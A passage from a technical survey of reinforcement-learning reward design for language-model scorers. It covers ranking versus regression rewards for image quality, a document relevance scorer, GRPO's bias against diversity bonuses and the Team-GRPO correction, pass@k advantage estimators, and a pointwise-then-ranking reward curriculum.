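However, the reward also doesn't depend on the scale of the policy's own scores. If the policy adds one point to every score, the ranks stay the same, and so do the rewards in parallel slices. The Thurstone reward doesn't change either, because the extra point cancels in $s_{i,k} - \bar s_j$. Squeezing all the ratings into a tenth of their range also leaves the Thurstone reward unchanged, because the gaps and the standard deviations shrink together. A policy that rates every image between 3.0 and 3.4 can therefore get the same reward as one that uses the full range from 1 to 5. If the variances were fixed, squeezing the ratings would change the reward, but adding a point to every score still wouldn't.

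Once all the scores have shifted, training can keep them there. Suppose every rating is one point too high except for one response that rates its image correctly. That image then ranks too low among the inflated ratings and the response loses reward, so the policy can't return to the human scale one response at a time.

Moving every score by the same amount doesn't affect how search results are sorted, but it does matter if someone wants to discard every image rated below 3 or compare ratings from two versions of a model. Spearman and Pearson correlations won't reveal the shift because it leaves both unchanged, so a developer should also check the average difference between the predicted and human scores.

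### Rewarding the gaps between scores

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, show how regression and ranking are related. If $s_i$ is the predicted score and $y_i$ the human one, the total squared error splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2 = \frac1N \sum_{i<j}\big[(s_i - s_j) - (y_i - y_j)\big]^2 + N(\bar s - \bar y)^2.$$

The first part measures errors in the gaps between scores, and the second measures a shift of the whole scale. If the human scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the predictions are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total squared error is 4, all of it from the shift. Regression penalises both parts. Ranking ignores the shift and, in its simplest form, depends only on whether each gap has the right sign.

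Their method rewards the size of the gaps. It compares each rating with the mean rating of every other image in the batch, as Wu and colleagues do, and gives the response

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\big[(s_{i,k} - \bar s_j) - (y_i - y_j)\big]^2\right).$$

If people rated two images 0.4 points apart, a predicted gap of 0.4 earns a higher reward than a gap of 1.5, although both have the right sign. The policy can no longer move its ratings closer together without losing reward, but it can still shift them all up or down. In one example from a dataset not used in training, people rated two images 2.96 and 2.32. The trained model rated them 4.10 and 3.50, so the gap was almost right but both ratings were more than a point too high. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts can happen without regression.

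They trained three models with each kind of reward on KonIQ-10k, a dataset of ordinary photos. The table shows average correlations on six test datasets.

| Model | Measure | Regression | Ranking | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | Pearson | 0.817 | 0.776 | 0.831 |
| | Spearman | 0.805 | 0.792 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Pearson | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.823 |
| | Spearman | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.807 |
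| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Pearson | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.815 |
| | Spearman | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.797 |

Ranking always has the lowest Pearson correlation, which depends on the spacing of the scores, but it does about as well as regression on Spearman correlation. This is expected from a reward that ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

The result conflicts with that of Wu and colleagues, who found ranking better than regression on both measures. The two teams trained on different datasets, and Li and colleagues had to reproduce the ranking method in their own setup. They also used a single random seed, and one of their ablations suggests that luck may strongly affect the results. With six images per batch, increasing the number of responses from six to eight lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.824 to 0.781. That drop is about three times the gap method's lead over regression with the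 smallest model, and it is hard to see why two extra responses would cause it.

The regression reward in this comparison is also rather crude. A rating gets 1 if it is within 0.35 of the human score and 0 otherwise, so a rating that is off by 0.4 gets the same reward as one that is off by 3. A pointwise reward that rises steadily as the error shrinks would be a stronger baseline.

### Adding an absolute anchor

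The simplest way to fix the scale is to add a reward for being close to the human score. Ye and colleagues do this for point clouds, which are three-dimensional objects made of coloured dots. A 9-billion-parameter model looks at six views of an object and rates its quality. With only 336 or 592 labelled objects to train on, they worried that a ranking reward alone would let the scores drift, so they added

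$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat y - y)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right)$$

to the Thurstone reward, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This anchor is weak. A prediction that is off by a quarter of the scale still earns 0.88, and the worst possible prediction earns 0.14.

They trained on two datasets separately, SJTU and WPC, and tested each model both on held-out objects from its own dataset and on four other datasets:

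| Training method | SJTU, own dataset (Pearson) | SJTU, other datasets (Spearman) | WPC, own dataset (Pearson) | WPC, other datasets (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.958 | 0.649 | 0.921 | 0.687 |
| Ranking reward | 0.927 | 0.665 | 0.891 | 0.695 |
| Ranking reward with anchor | 0.945 | 0.676 | 0.914 | 0.706 |

Ranking alone did worse than supervised training on a model's own dataset but slightly better on the others, which fits the idea that order transfers between datasets more easily than scale. The anchor recovered 58% of the lost Pearson correlation with SJTU and 77% with WPC. Results on other datasets also improved by 0.011 in both cases, even though the anchor ties the model to one dataset's scale. Most of the results come from single runs, so gains this small are only suggestive. Correlations can't detect a uniform shift, so they don't show whether the anchor stopped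 the drift as intended.

### A ranking reward for a document scorer

A search model that reads many documents together can compare them, but it has to work through a long list in several steps. A pointwise scorer rates each document separately, so it can process them all in parallel. *ERANK* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks documents against each other only during training, so the finished model can still score them separately and stay fast.

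Their policy reads a search query and one document, reasons about them, and writes a relevance score from 0 to 10. In training, each query has $N = 20$ documents, and the policy scores each one $G = 5$ times. Instead of forming five slices, the program sorts all 100 scores together, and tied scores all take the best rank in the tie. The rewards are:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Score for a relevant document | 1 divided by its rank |
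| Score for an irrelevant document, level with or above the lowest score for a relevant one | −1 divided by the best rank of any relevant score |
| Score for an irrelevant document, below all the relevant scores | $1 - (s-t)^2/100$ |
| No readable score | −1 |

Here $s$ is the policy's score and $t$ is a reference score from the same model before reinforcement learning. The reference anchors the scores of irrelevant documents, which could otherwise take any sufficiently low value.

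Cai and colleagues illustrate this with three documents and two scores for each. The relevant document gets 8 and 7, one irrelevant document gets 8 and 4, and the other gets 7 and 6. The relevant document's scores rank first and third, so they earn 1 and 1/3. The irrelevant documents' 8 and 7 tie with those scores and earn −1 each. Their 6 and 4 are below both relevant scores, so the rewards for these depend on how close they are to the reference.

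When all the scores are sorted together, responses to the same document also compete with each other. Suppose a relevant document gets 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7, and every score for an irrelevant document is below 7. The order is already perfect, but the rewards are 1, 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.2, so training discourages the 8s and the 7. This pushes scores for relevant documents towards 10, even when a lower score would be more accurate. A single mistaken low score for a relevant document can also penalise scores for irrelevant ones. If the policy gives the relevant document 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2, every score of 2 or more for an irrelevant document earns −1.

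In an ablation with a 4-billion-parameter model, Cai and colleagues compared this reward with another rank-based reward, this one modelled on NDCG, and with a pointwise reward for matching the scores of a larger model, QwQ-32B. The BRIGHT, BEIR and TREC DL scores are NDCG for the top ten documents, while the FollowIR score measures how well the ranking follows instructions.

| Training | BRIGHT | FollowIR | BEIR, five datasets | TREC DL | Average |
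|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.0 | 11.2 | 30.0 | 68.1 | 32.8 |
| Pointwise reward | 22.3 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 62.6 | 31.1 |
| NDCG-based reward | 21.5 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 33.8 |
| Reward based on 1/rank | 22.7 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 68.9 | 33.8 |

Both ranking rewards raised the average by a point, and the pointwise reward lowered it. But the ranking rewards used relevance labels, while the pointwise reward was based only on matching QwQ-32B's scores, which the model had already learned to imitate in supervised training. QwQ-32B scores 66.1 on TREC DL, lower than the smaller model did before reinforcement learning, so imitating it more closely was unlikely to help there. A pointwise reward based on the relevance labels would make a fairer comparison.

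The finished model ranked documents about six times as fast as two 7-billion-parameter models that read several documents together, partly because it is smaller. It beat both on BRIGHT but did worse on the full BEIR benchmark and on TREC DL, which mostly test ordinary searches.

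## Crediting each response when a set is rewarded together

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model four times where to shop online for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time. Reinforcement learning often makes such repetition worse. Ordinary GRPO training reduced the number of distinct answers a smaller Llama model gave in ten attempts from 5.3 to 2.1.

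A developer can counter this by rewarding each response partly for how much it differs from the others in its group. A similar reward helps when the policy should reproduce a spread of opinions, such as answering "yes" 30% of the time if 30% of people do. In both cases, a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, so subtracting the group's mean reward changes what the policy learns.

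### What the group mean does to these rewards

A response $y$ can affect the group's total reward in two ways. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward it can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other $G-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. The developer's objective $J$ is the expected mean reward of a group. For GRPO without division by the standard deviation, Gao and colleagues prove that

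$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

$$\text{GRPO update} \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{\text{ext}(y)}{G-1}\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

The proof is short:

1. The policy affects the rewards only through the responses it writes. The gradient of the group's total reward therefore multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by the whole total, which averages to $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$.
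2. GRPO multiplies it by the response's reward minus the group mean. Up to a constant factor, this is the response's reward minus the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, which averages to $\text{own}(y) - \text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$.
3. With pointwise rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every response, so it drops out like any constant baseline. With rewards that depend on the group, it varies with $y$ and doesn't drop out.

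So the true gradient weights a response's effect on its groupmates' rewards by $+1$, while GRPO weights it by $-1/(G-1)$. GRPO therefore discourages a response that raises its groupmates' rewards and encourages one that lowers them. A baseline from outside the group, such as an average over other prompts, weights this effect by zero.

### Two different answers, no advantage

Suppose a response of quality $q$ earns $q(1 + \lambda D)$, where $D$ is its mean distance from its groupmates, from 0 for copies to 1 for completely different answers. With two responses of quality 0.8 and $\lambda = 2$, each earns $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ if they differ completely and 0.8 if they are copies. The varied pair scores three times as high, but in both cases each reward equals the group's mean, so all the advantages are zero.

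If the qualities differ, the bonus does harm. Two completely different responses with qualities of 0.9 and 0.7 earn rewards of 2.7 and 2.1, so their advantages are $+0.3$ and $-0.3$. Without the bonus they would be $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, so the bonus triples the push towards the better response and away from the other. When Gao and colleagues trained with two responses per prompt and raised $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1 to 2, the mean distance between responses fell from 0.193 to 0.186 to 0.147.

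Larger groups recover part of the bonus. Take a bonus that GRPO adds to the quality score and that depends equally on both members of each pair. Being different raises a response's own bonus by some amount, and raises its groupmates' bonuses by the same amount in total. The true gradient counts both and GRPO subtracts a share of the second, so the fraction that survives is

$$\frac{1 - \frac{1}{G-1}}{2} = \frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}.$$

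This is zero for two responses, 33% for four and 43% for eight, and it never reaches 50%.

### Win rates and the choice of objective

When rewards are win rates, the developer wants responses to compete, and GRPO's update encourages those that beat their groupmates. A group's win rates always average one half, so $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$ is constant, and giving $\text{ext}(y)$ a weight of $+1$ would completely cancel the differences in $\text{own}(y)$ between responses.

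The theorem doesn't determine which objective a developer should choose. A weight of $+1$ makes sense if users will see several responses, or if the policy's answers should match a population's. If each response should simply do well given the others in its group, the right weight is 0, and Gao and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for that case too. There is no obvious reason to give a diversity bonus a negative weight.

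### Crediting what a response adds

Their correction, Team-GRPO, asks how much worse off the group would be without a given response. If $T$ is the group's total reward and $T_{-i}$ is the total recomputed as if response $i$ had never existed, then

$$A_i = T - \frac{G}{G-1}\,T_{-i}.$$

This equals $G$ times the change that response $i$ makes to the group's mean reward. Since $T_{-i}$ doesn't depend on response $i$, it is a valid baseline, and the expected update follows the true gradient.

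For example, suppose the policy suggests Amazon twice, with quality 0.9 each time, and Bellroy once, with quality 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the group's mean reward is 1.1.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Group mean without it | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.125 | +0.025 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Amazon | 1.125 | +0.025 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Bellroy | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.9 | +0.6 |

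GRPO encourages the repeated answer because its reward is slightly above the mean, whereas Team-GRPO discourages it because including either copy lowers the mean.

The correction takes almost no extra computation if the reward uses distances between pairs, because the program already has those distances and only has to leave out one response at a time. If a judge scores the group as a whole, the correction needs $G$ more judge calls per group.

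When a set has only two responses, removing one leaves a single response with nothing to differ from. In that case, Team-GRPO gives each response the pair's total reward minus a baseline estimated from the other response and the rest of the batch. In the first example, the total is 4.8 if the responses differ and 1.6 if they are copies. A baseline of 3.2 would give each response $+1.6$ if they differ and $-1.6$ if they are copies.

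Team-GRPO's updates are somewhat noisier than GRPO's. In exact calculations on small problems, their variance at an equal step size was 1.1 to 2.1 times as large with four or more responses, and 5.3 times as large with three. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but doesn't remove GRPO's bias.

*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead samples several groups for the same prompt, compares their diversity scores, and gives more of each group's reward to the responses that contributed most. Comparing whole groups avoids the zero advantages but requires several groups per prompt.

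### When a larger bonus is enough

With four responses in a set, GRPO keeps only a third of a bonus, so a developer could triple the bonus to compensate. This works if the bonus is added to the quality score and depends equally on both responses in each pair. For $G$ responses, the multiplier is $2(G-1)/(G-2)$, which is 7/3 for eight. No multiplier works for two responses, because GRPO removes the entire bonus.

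Gao and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that chose among four options of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus when its responses differed. The best policy for the group picks the options about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4% of the time. GRPO with four responses settled at 88% and 12% for the top two and never picked the others. With the bonus tripled, GRPO came within about one percentage point of the best shares.

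If the reward multiplies quality by distance, as in the shop example, no multiplier is exactly right, because a good response gains more from being different than a poor one does. In exact calculations, the best multiplier recovered only 11% of the achievable objective with two responses, but 89% with four and 96% with eight. Tuning the bonus may therefore be good enough with eight responses.

### Matching a spread of opinions

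GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Gao and colleagues asked the policy to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. A response's reward is twice the share of people in that country who gave the same answer, minus the share of the other responses in its group that gave it. The group's expected mean reward is highest when the policy gives each answer as often as people in the survey did.

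With two responses, the penalty for repetition is the same for both and cancels out. If 45% of people chose one answer and 30% chose another, and the policy gives one of each, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, so GRPO encourages the more popular answer. It can't discourage repetition, because two identical answers both get an advantage of zero. The theory therefore predicts that the policy will eventually always give the most popular answer.

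Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) had already found a partial remedy in *Sample What You Say*, where they trained models to sample from distributions stated in the prompt. Models are bad at this. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

They first divided 256 responses into four sets of 64, gave each set one shared score for how well it matched the target, and compared the scores. The advantages were no longer zero, but the error on most of the training distributions didn't fall. They point out that even a perfect sampler rarely matches the target exactly in 64 draws, so the score can favour a policy that never gives rare answers. Noise from the other 63 responses in each set probably also contributed to the failure.

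Giving each response a separate reward worked. The reward was twice the difference between the target share of the response's answer and the share of its groupmates that gave the same answer. If an answer should appear 30% of the time and half the groupmates gave it, the reward is $2(0.3 - 0.5) = -0.4$. This doubles the penalty for repetition in Gao and colleagues' reward, as the true gradient requires. When the prompt stated the survey shares, the remaining mismatch was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the best sampling temperature.

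GRPO still subtracts the group's mean from this reward, which pushes the policy slightly towards fewer answers. This push has weight $1/G$, so it hardly matters with the groups of 64 responses that Arabi and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues tried smaller groups. The table shows the squared distance from the survey shares on 510 unseen questions. Lower is better, and the untrained model scored 0.197.

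| Training | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward, group mean subtracted | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two responses, GRPO made the model much worse. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's answers were the same. Training without a group baseline worked far better. With groups of eight, Arabi and colleagues' simpler method did as well as Team-GRPO, so the full correction matters mainly for small groups.

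The main theorem doesn't cover dividing by the standard deviation. With two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the bonus still cancels. Larger groups have no simple formula, so Gao and colleagues calculated the effect numerically. The division didn't help in training, where the errors were 0.508 for two responses and 0.207 for four.

### Varied answers to open-ended prompts

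Survey answers are single letters, which makes the theory easy to check. NoveltyBench is closer to ordinary use. The model gives ten answers to each open-ended prompt, and the benchmark counts the distinct ones. It also computes a utility score by adding up the quality of the new answers, with later answers given less weight. Gao and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on other prompts, using the reward $q(1 + 2D)$.

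| Training | Utility | Distinct answers in ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 responses | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 responses | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 responses | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model trained with two responses gave 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Team-GRPO mostly preserved the variety the model had before training. Its first answers were also worse than GRPO's, so the GRPO model is better for someone who reads only one answer.

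Team-GRPO achieved higher utility than GRPO, by 1.16 with two responses and 0.56 with eight, averaged over three runs. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also rated Team-GRPO's sets higher, though by only 0.26 points with eight responses. GRPO had moved further from the original model, but Team-GRPO still scored higher when the two had moved equally far.

These experiments used one fairly small model, trained only a small set of added weights, and ran for at most 500 steps. Results from larger models are more favorable to GRPO. The 2025 study that began with the leather wallet used ordinary group-mean advantages with eight responses, and multiplied each response's quality by its distance from the others. This training raised the 70-billion-parameter model from 2.95 distinct answers in ten to 4.26, while GRPO without the diversity term lowered the number to 2.31. The model's win rate on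 the AlpacaEval benchmark was also higher, at 80.4% compared with 73.3% for plain GRPO. In that study, a response that matches all its groupmates gets a reward of zero, whereas in Gao and colleagues' it keeps its full quality score. A strong enough diversity bonus can apparently still work even when it is weakened.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits each response with its contribution to the group's diversity, measured by comparing the group with and without that response, and adds this credit to the GRPO advantage. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, scored on single answers, rose from 47.2% to 52.8%. The main comparison is with training that has no diversity reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from crediting responses individually and how much from rewarding diversity at all.

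### At least one success in $k$ attempts

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check several attempts and keep a correct one. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A policy that solves a problem 20% of the time has a pass@8 of $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) treats pass@k as one case of a broader objective, the joint usefulness of $k$ responses.

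If every response in a group earns 1 whenever any of them is correct, their rewards are all equal and their advantages are zero. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, instead subtract from each response's reward what the group would have earned without that response, so a response gets credit only if it is the group's sole success. They also show that subtracting the mean of these advantages changes the objective, an early special case of the problem that Gao and colleagues describe.

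With $k = G$, a group with two successes gives the policy no training signal. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) therefore lets $k$ be smaller than $G$ and averages over all subsets of $k$ responses. In the version tested, each response's credit is its average improvement over the best of $k-1$ others. This credit is never negative, so even on easy prompts the update pushes up the probability of most responses, which adds noise.

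Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, remove this excess. Subtracting the other responses' average score would bias the update, because each response also serves as a competitor in the others' scores. They recompute those scores without it. The result is the average success of the subsets that contain a response minus the average success of those that don't. For $G = 4$ and $k = 2$, the advantages are, up to a constant factor:

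| Correct responses | Ordinary correctness reward | Walder and Karkhanis | Takashiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | correct +1, wrong −0.33 | correct +1, wrong 0 | correct +1, wrong −0.33 |
| 2 of 4 | correct +0.67, wrong −0.67 | correct +0.67, wrong 0 | correct +0.33, wrong −0.33 |
| 3 of 4 | correct +0.33, wrong −1 | correct +0.33, wrong 0 | 0 for all |

The last two columns give the same update on average. With three correct responses, every pair contains a success, so the last column provides no learning signal. Both pass@2 methods give more weight to harder prompts.

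Takashiro and colleagues report that their version lowered an estimate of the gradient's variance by 77.4% on a 3-billion-parameter model. It raised pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with Walder and Karkhanis' method. Their version can't run with $k = G$ because it needs at least one response outside each subset.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, derived nearly the same advantages in a different way. They first split the responses into separate subsets with a shared reward each, then instead drew overlapping subsets at random, and finally replaced the random draws with a formula for the average over all subsets. Drawing subsets at random from 32 responses gave about the same pass@k as splitting 128 responses. Their formula differs from Takashiro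 and colleagues' only by a constant and a division by the standard deviation.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety directly. A judge sorts eight responses by their reasoning strategy. The reward for each subset is the fraction of its responses that are correct, multiplied by the ratio of distinct strategies to responses. Four responses with two correct answers and three strategies earn $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. Each response gets the average advantage of the subsets that contain it, so using a new strategy can raise the advantage of even a wrong response. The method raised pass@k by up to 20%, whereas GRPO did worse than the untrained model from about 32 attempts, with or without a diversity bonus. The group mean would have weakened that bonus, which may explain part of the difference. On the opinion questions, Gao and colleagues found that averaging over pairs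 in this way did about as well as Team-GRPO, with errors of 0.078 for four responses and 0.074 for eight.

Training for pass@k can make single attempts worse. When Walder and Karkhanis trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics with $k = 8$ instead of $k = 1$, its pass@8 rose from 37.1% to 42.6%, but its pass@1 fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. The two goals don't conflict on any one problem, since a policy that always answers correctly maximises both. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that helps with hard prompts can hurt on easy ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a pass@k update lowers pass@1 when the two gradients conflict in this way and the step is small enough. Chen and colleagues found no such loss in their experiments, so the effect depends on the model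 and the mix of prompts. A developer who trains for pass@k should therefore track pass@1 as well.

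## Starting with scores and adding ranking rewards later

Song and colleagues blamed two problems for their failed ranking run, and giving each score its own reward addresses only one of them. The other was that the model had to learn to rank before it knew how to score. To address this, they used a reward curriculum, a planned change of reward during training. The model first learned from a pointwise reward, and they added ranking rewards later.

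### Why the order could matter

A ranking reward for one score depends on the other scores, and early in training many of those are wrong.

Suppose sentence pair A deserves a 4 and pair B deserves a 2. A response earns 1 if it scores A above the policy's current score for B, and 0 otherwise. One response correctly gives A a 4, and another gives it a 3. If the policy scores B at random from 1 to 5, separately for each response, the correct response earns 1 60% of the time and the wrong one does so 40% of the time. The correct response therefore earns more in 36% of cases, the wrong one earns more in 16%, and they tie in the rest. Now suppose the policy has improved and gives B a 2 half the time, a 1 a quarter of the time, and a 3 a quarter of the time. The correct response now always earns 1, so the wrong one never earns more.

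A rank among 24 scores is less noisy than a single comparison. If the human scores run evenly from 1 to 5, a one-point error moves an input nearly five places on average, even if the policy scores the other 23 inputs at random. That randomness typically moves the input about two places. So noise alone is a weak reason to delay a reward based on rank.

Bias is a stronger reason to start with scores. Suppose the untrained policy gives half of the other inputs a 1 and the rest a 2, regardless of their correct scores. An input whose correct score is 3 belongs in the middle of the ranking, but scoring it 3 puts it at the top, about 12 places too high. Scoring it 2 puts it only 6 places too high. The rank reward is 0.50 for the correct score and 0.74 for the wrong one, so training would reinforce the policy's bias. Unlike noise, this doesn't average out over more samples. A pointwise reward gives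 the correct score 1 and the wrong one 0.75, regardless of the rest of the batch.

### The two stages

The model answers in a fixed form such as "yes(4)", where "yes" means that the sentences are similar under the condition. The reward in stage one is

$$R_1 = R_{\text{point}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{yes/no}} + \lambda R_{\text{format}}.$$

The pointwise reward $R_{\text{point}}$ is, as before, 1 minus a quarter of the error. The yes/no reward is 1 if the model's score and the human score are both at least 3 or both below 3, and 0 otherwise. The format reward is for writing the answer in the required form. The paper gives its weight $\lambda$ as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another. The discrepancy should matter little once the model follows the format, because the format reward is then the same for the whole group and cancels out.

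Song and colleagues added the yes/no reward because models tend to settle on safe, middle scores. If a policy can't tell whether a pair deserves 1, 3 or 5, answering 3 earns an average pointwise reward of 0.67, while answering 1 or 5 earns only 0.5. The yes/no reward makes some of these safe answers less attractive. If a pair deserves a 2, a 1 and a 3 are both off by one point, but only the 1 earns the extra 0.25.

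Stage two drops the yes/no and format rewards and adds two ranking rewards:

$$R_2 = R_{\text{point}} + 1.5\,R_{\text{pair}} + R_{\text{list}}.$$

The pairwise reward $R_{\text{pair}}$ and the listwise reward $R_{\text{list}}$ are the slice rewards described earlier. $R_{\text{pair}}$ compares an input with its twin, which has the same two sentences but a different condition. $R_{\text{list}}$ drops by 1/23 for each place an input is out of position among the 24 scores.

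For example, suppose an input deserves a 4 and its twin correctly gets a 2. Suppose also that giving the input a 3 would rank it four places too low in the slice, and giving it a 2 would rank it nine places too low.

| Score given | Pointwise | Pairwise × 1.5 | Listwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.83 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.11 |

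The first point of error lowers the reward by 0.61 and the second lowers it by another 1.78, mostly because the input is now tied with its twin. The pairwise reward has more influence than its weight of 1.5 suggests because GRPO uses only reward differences within a group, and this reward drops sharply when the order is lost.

### What each stage added

The table shows correlations with human scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, multiplied by 100.

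| Training | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 37.90 | 38.54 |
| Supervised, writing the score as text | 40.42 | 40.83 |
| Supervised regression with a correlation loss | 46.44 | 46.59 |
| Stage one without the yes/no reward | 44.19 | 43.54 |
| Stage one | 44.77 | 44.45 |
| Both stages, no listwise reward | 46.71 | 46.37 |
| Both stages, no pairwise reward | 47.60 | 47.59 |
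| Both stages | 48.18 | 48.27 |

Stage one produced two thirds of the total improvement in Spearman correlation, and stage two added 3.41 points. The gain from stage two looks real, because Song and colleagues also ran both stages with 4 and with 12 responses per input, and stage two added 2.92 and 2.47 points. The run with 12 responses had the highest score of the three after stage one (45.51) but not after stage two (47.98), so a better first stage didn't guarantee a better result.

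The evidence for the individual rewards is weaker. Removing the pairwise reward lowered the result by 0.58 points, but changing only the weights in stage two moved it between 47.30 and 48.18, a range of 0.88 points, so the difference could be chance. Removing the listwise reward lowered the result by 1.47 points, more than that range, so the listwise reward probably helps.

The full method also improved smaller models, raising a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 25.25 to 44.34 and a 4-billion-parameter model from 37.97 to 46.23. The smaller model's final score was about level with that of GPT-4o given worked examples (44.23). On a version of the dataset with corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.08, compared with 72.09 for ordinary supervised training. This 4-point lead is about half the lead on the original dataset, so part of the original lead may come from how bad labels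 affect the two methods.

Song and colleagues then tried the method on rating English-to-Chinese translations from 0 to 100. These inputs have no twins, so stage one used only the pointwise reward for accuracy and stage two added only the listwise reward.

| Training | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 45.03 | 44.18 |
| Supervised | 50.90 | 51.09 |
| Stage one | 51.72 | 50.58 |
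| Both stages | 54.33 | 51.09 |

Here stage two raised the Spearman correlation by 2.61 points but the Pearson correlation by only 0.51, which left Pearson level with supervised training. This is expected when the reward depends only on order. In the text-similarity task both correlations rose together, perhaps because measures of order and spacing can't differ much when there are only five possible scores.

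### Does the curriculum explain the result?

Song and colleagues take the failure of their first ranking run as evidence that the curriculum is necessary. But besides skipping the first stage, that run used a single reward for the batch and had no pointwise or pairwise reward. Their results therefore don't rule out that the stage-two reward would work just as well from the first step.

Two more runs would help settle this. The first would use the stage-two reward from the start, for as many steps as the two stages combined. If it also reached about 48, the order of the rewards wouldn't matter. The second would use only the stage-one reward for the same number of steps, to show how much of the later gain comes from longer training.

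The existing ablations partly answer the second question. The version without the listwise reward also had a second stage, and it reached 46.71. The paper doesn't give step counts, but if that stage was as long as the full version's, longer training can explain at most 1.94 of the 3.41 points.

The regression baseline used its correlation loss from the first step and still beat stage one by 1.67 points, which is some evidence that a curriculum isn't needed. However, that loss gives the model a much more precise signal than a reward does.

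The closest experiment to the missing run comes from Cai and colleagues, whose policy scores documents one at a time before the program ranks all the scores together. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this ranking reward, without any earlier training on the task, and its average over four search benchmarks rose from 12.7 to 31.8. Supervised training on scores reached 32.8, and following it with the ranking reward reached 33.8. Learning to score first therefore added 2 points, but the ranking reward alone achieved 19.1 of the 21.1-point total gain, using 2,048 search queries compared with 14,799 for the supervised stage.

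This makes it doubtful that a model must learn to score before it can learn from ranks, though the comparison isn't exact. Cai and colleagues' reward is partly pointwise, because it also keeps the scores of correctly ranked irrelevant documents close to a reference. Telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones may also be easier than sorting sentence pairs into five grades.

Wu and colleagues also used a ranking reward from the start, to train their image-quality model. Its average Spearman correlation on eight datasets rose from 0.708 to 0.777. Before training, the model was already far better at its task than the text-similarity model was at its own, which would explain why it didn't need a scoring stage. Yet it improved most on some of the kinds of image where it had been weakest. Its correlation rose from 0.458 to 0.598 on images with haze removed by software and from 0.603 to 0.756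 on artificially enlarged ones, but only from 0.848 to 0.875 on smartphone photos. Q-Insight, a separate system with a pointwise reward, reached 0.601 and 0.724 on the two weak categories, so most of the improvement there doesn't depend on ranking.

### Supervised warm starts

A warm start, meaning supervised training on example outputs before reinforcement learning, is more common than a pointwise first stage. It addresses a different problem, which is that some models almost never write an answer that earns a reward, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce.

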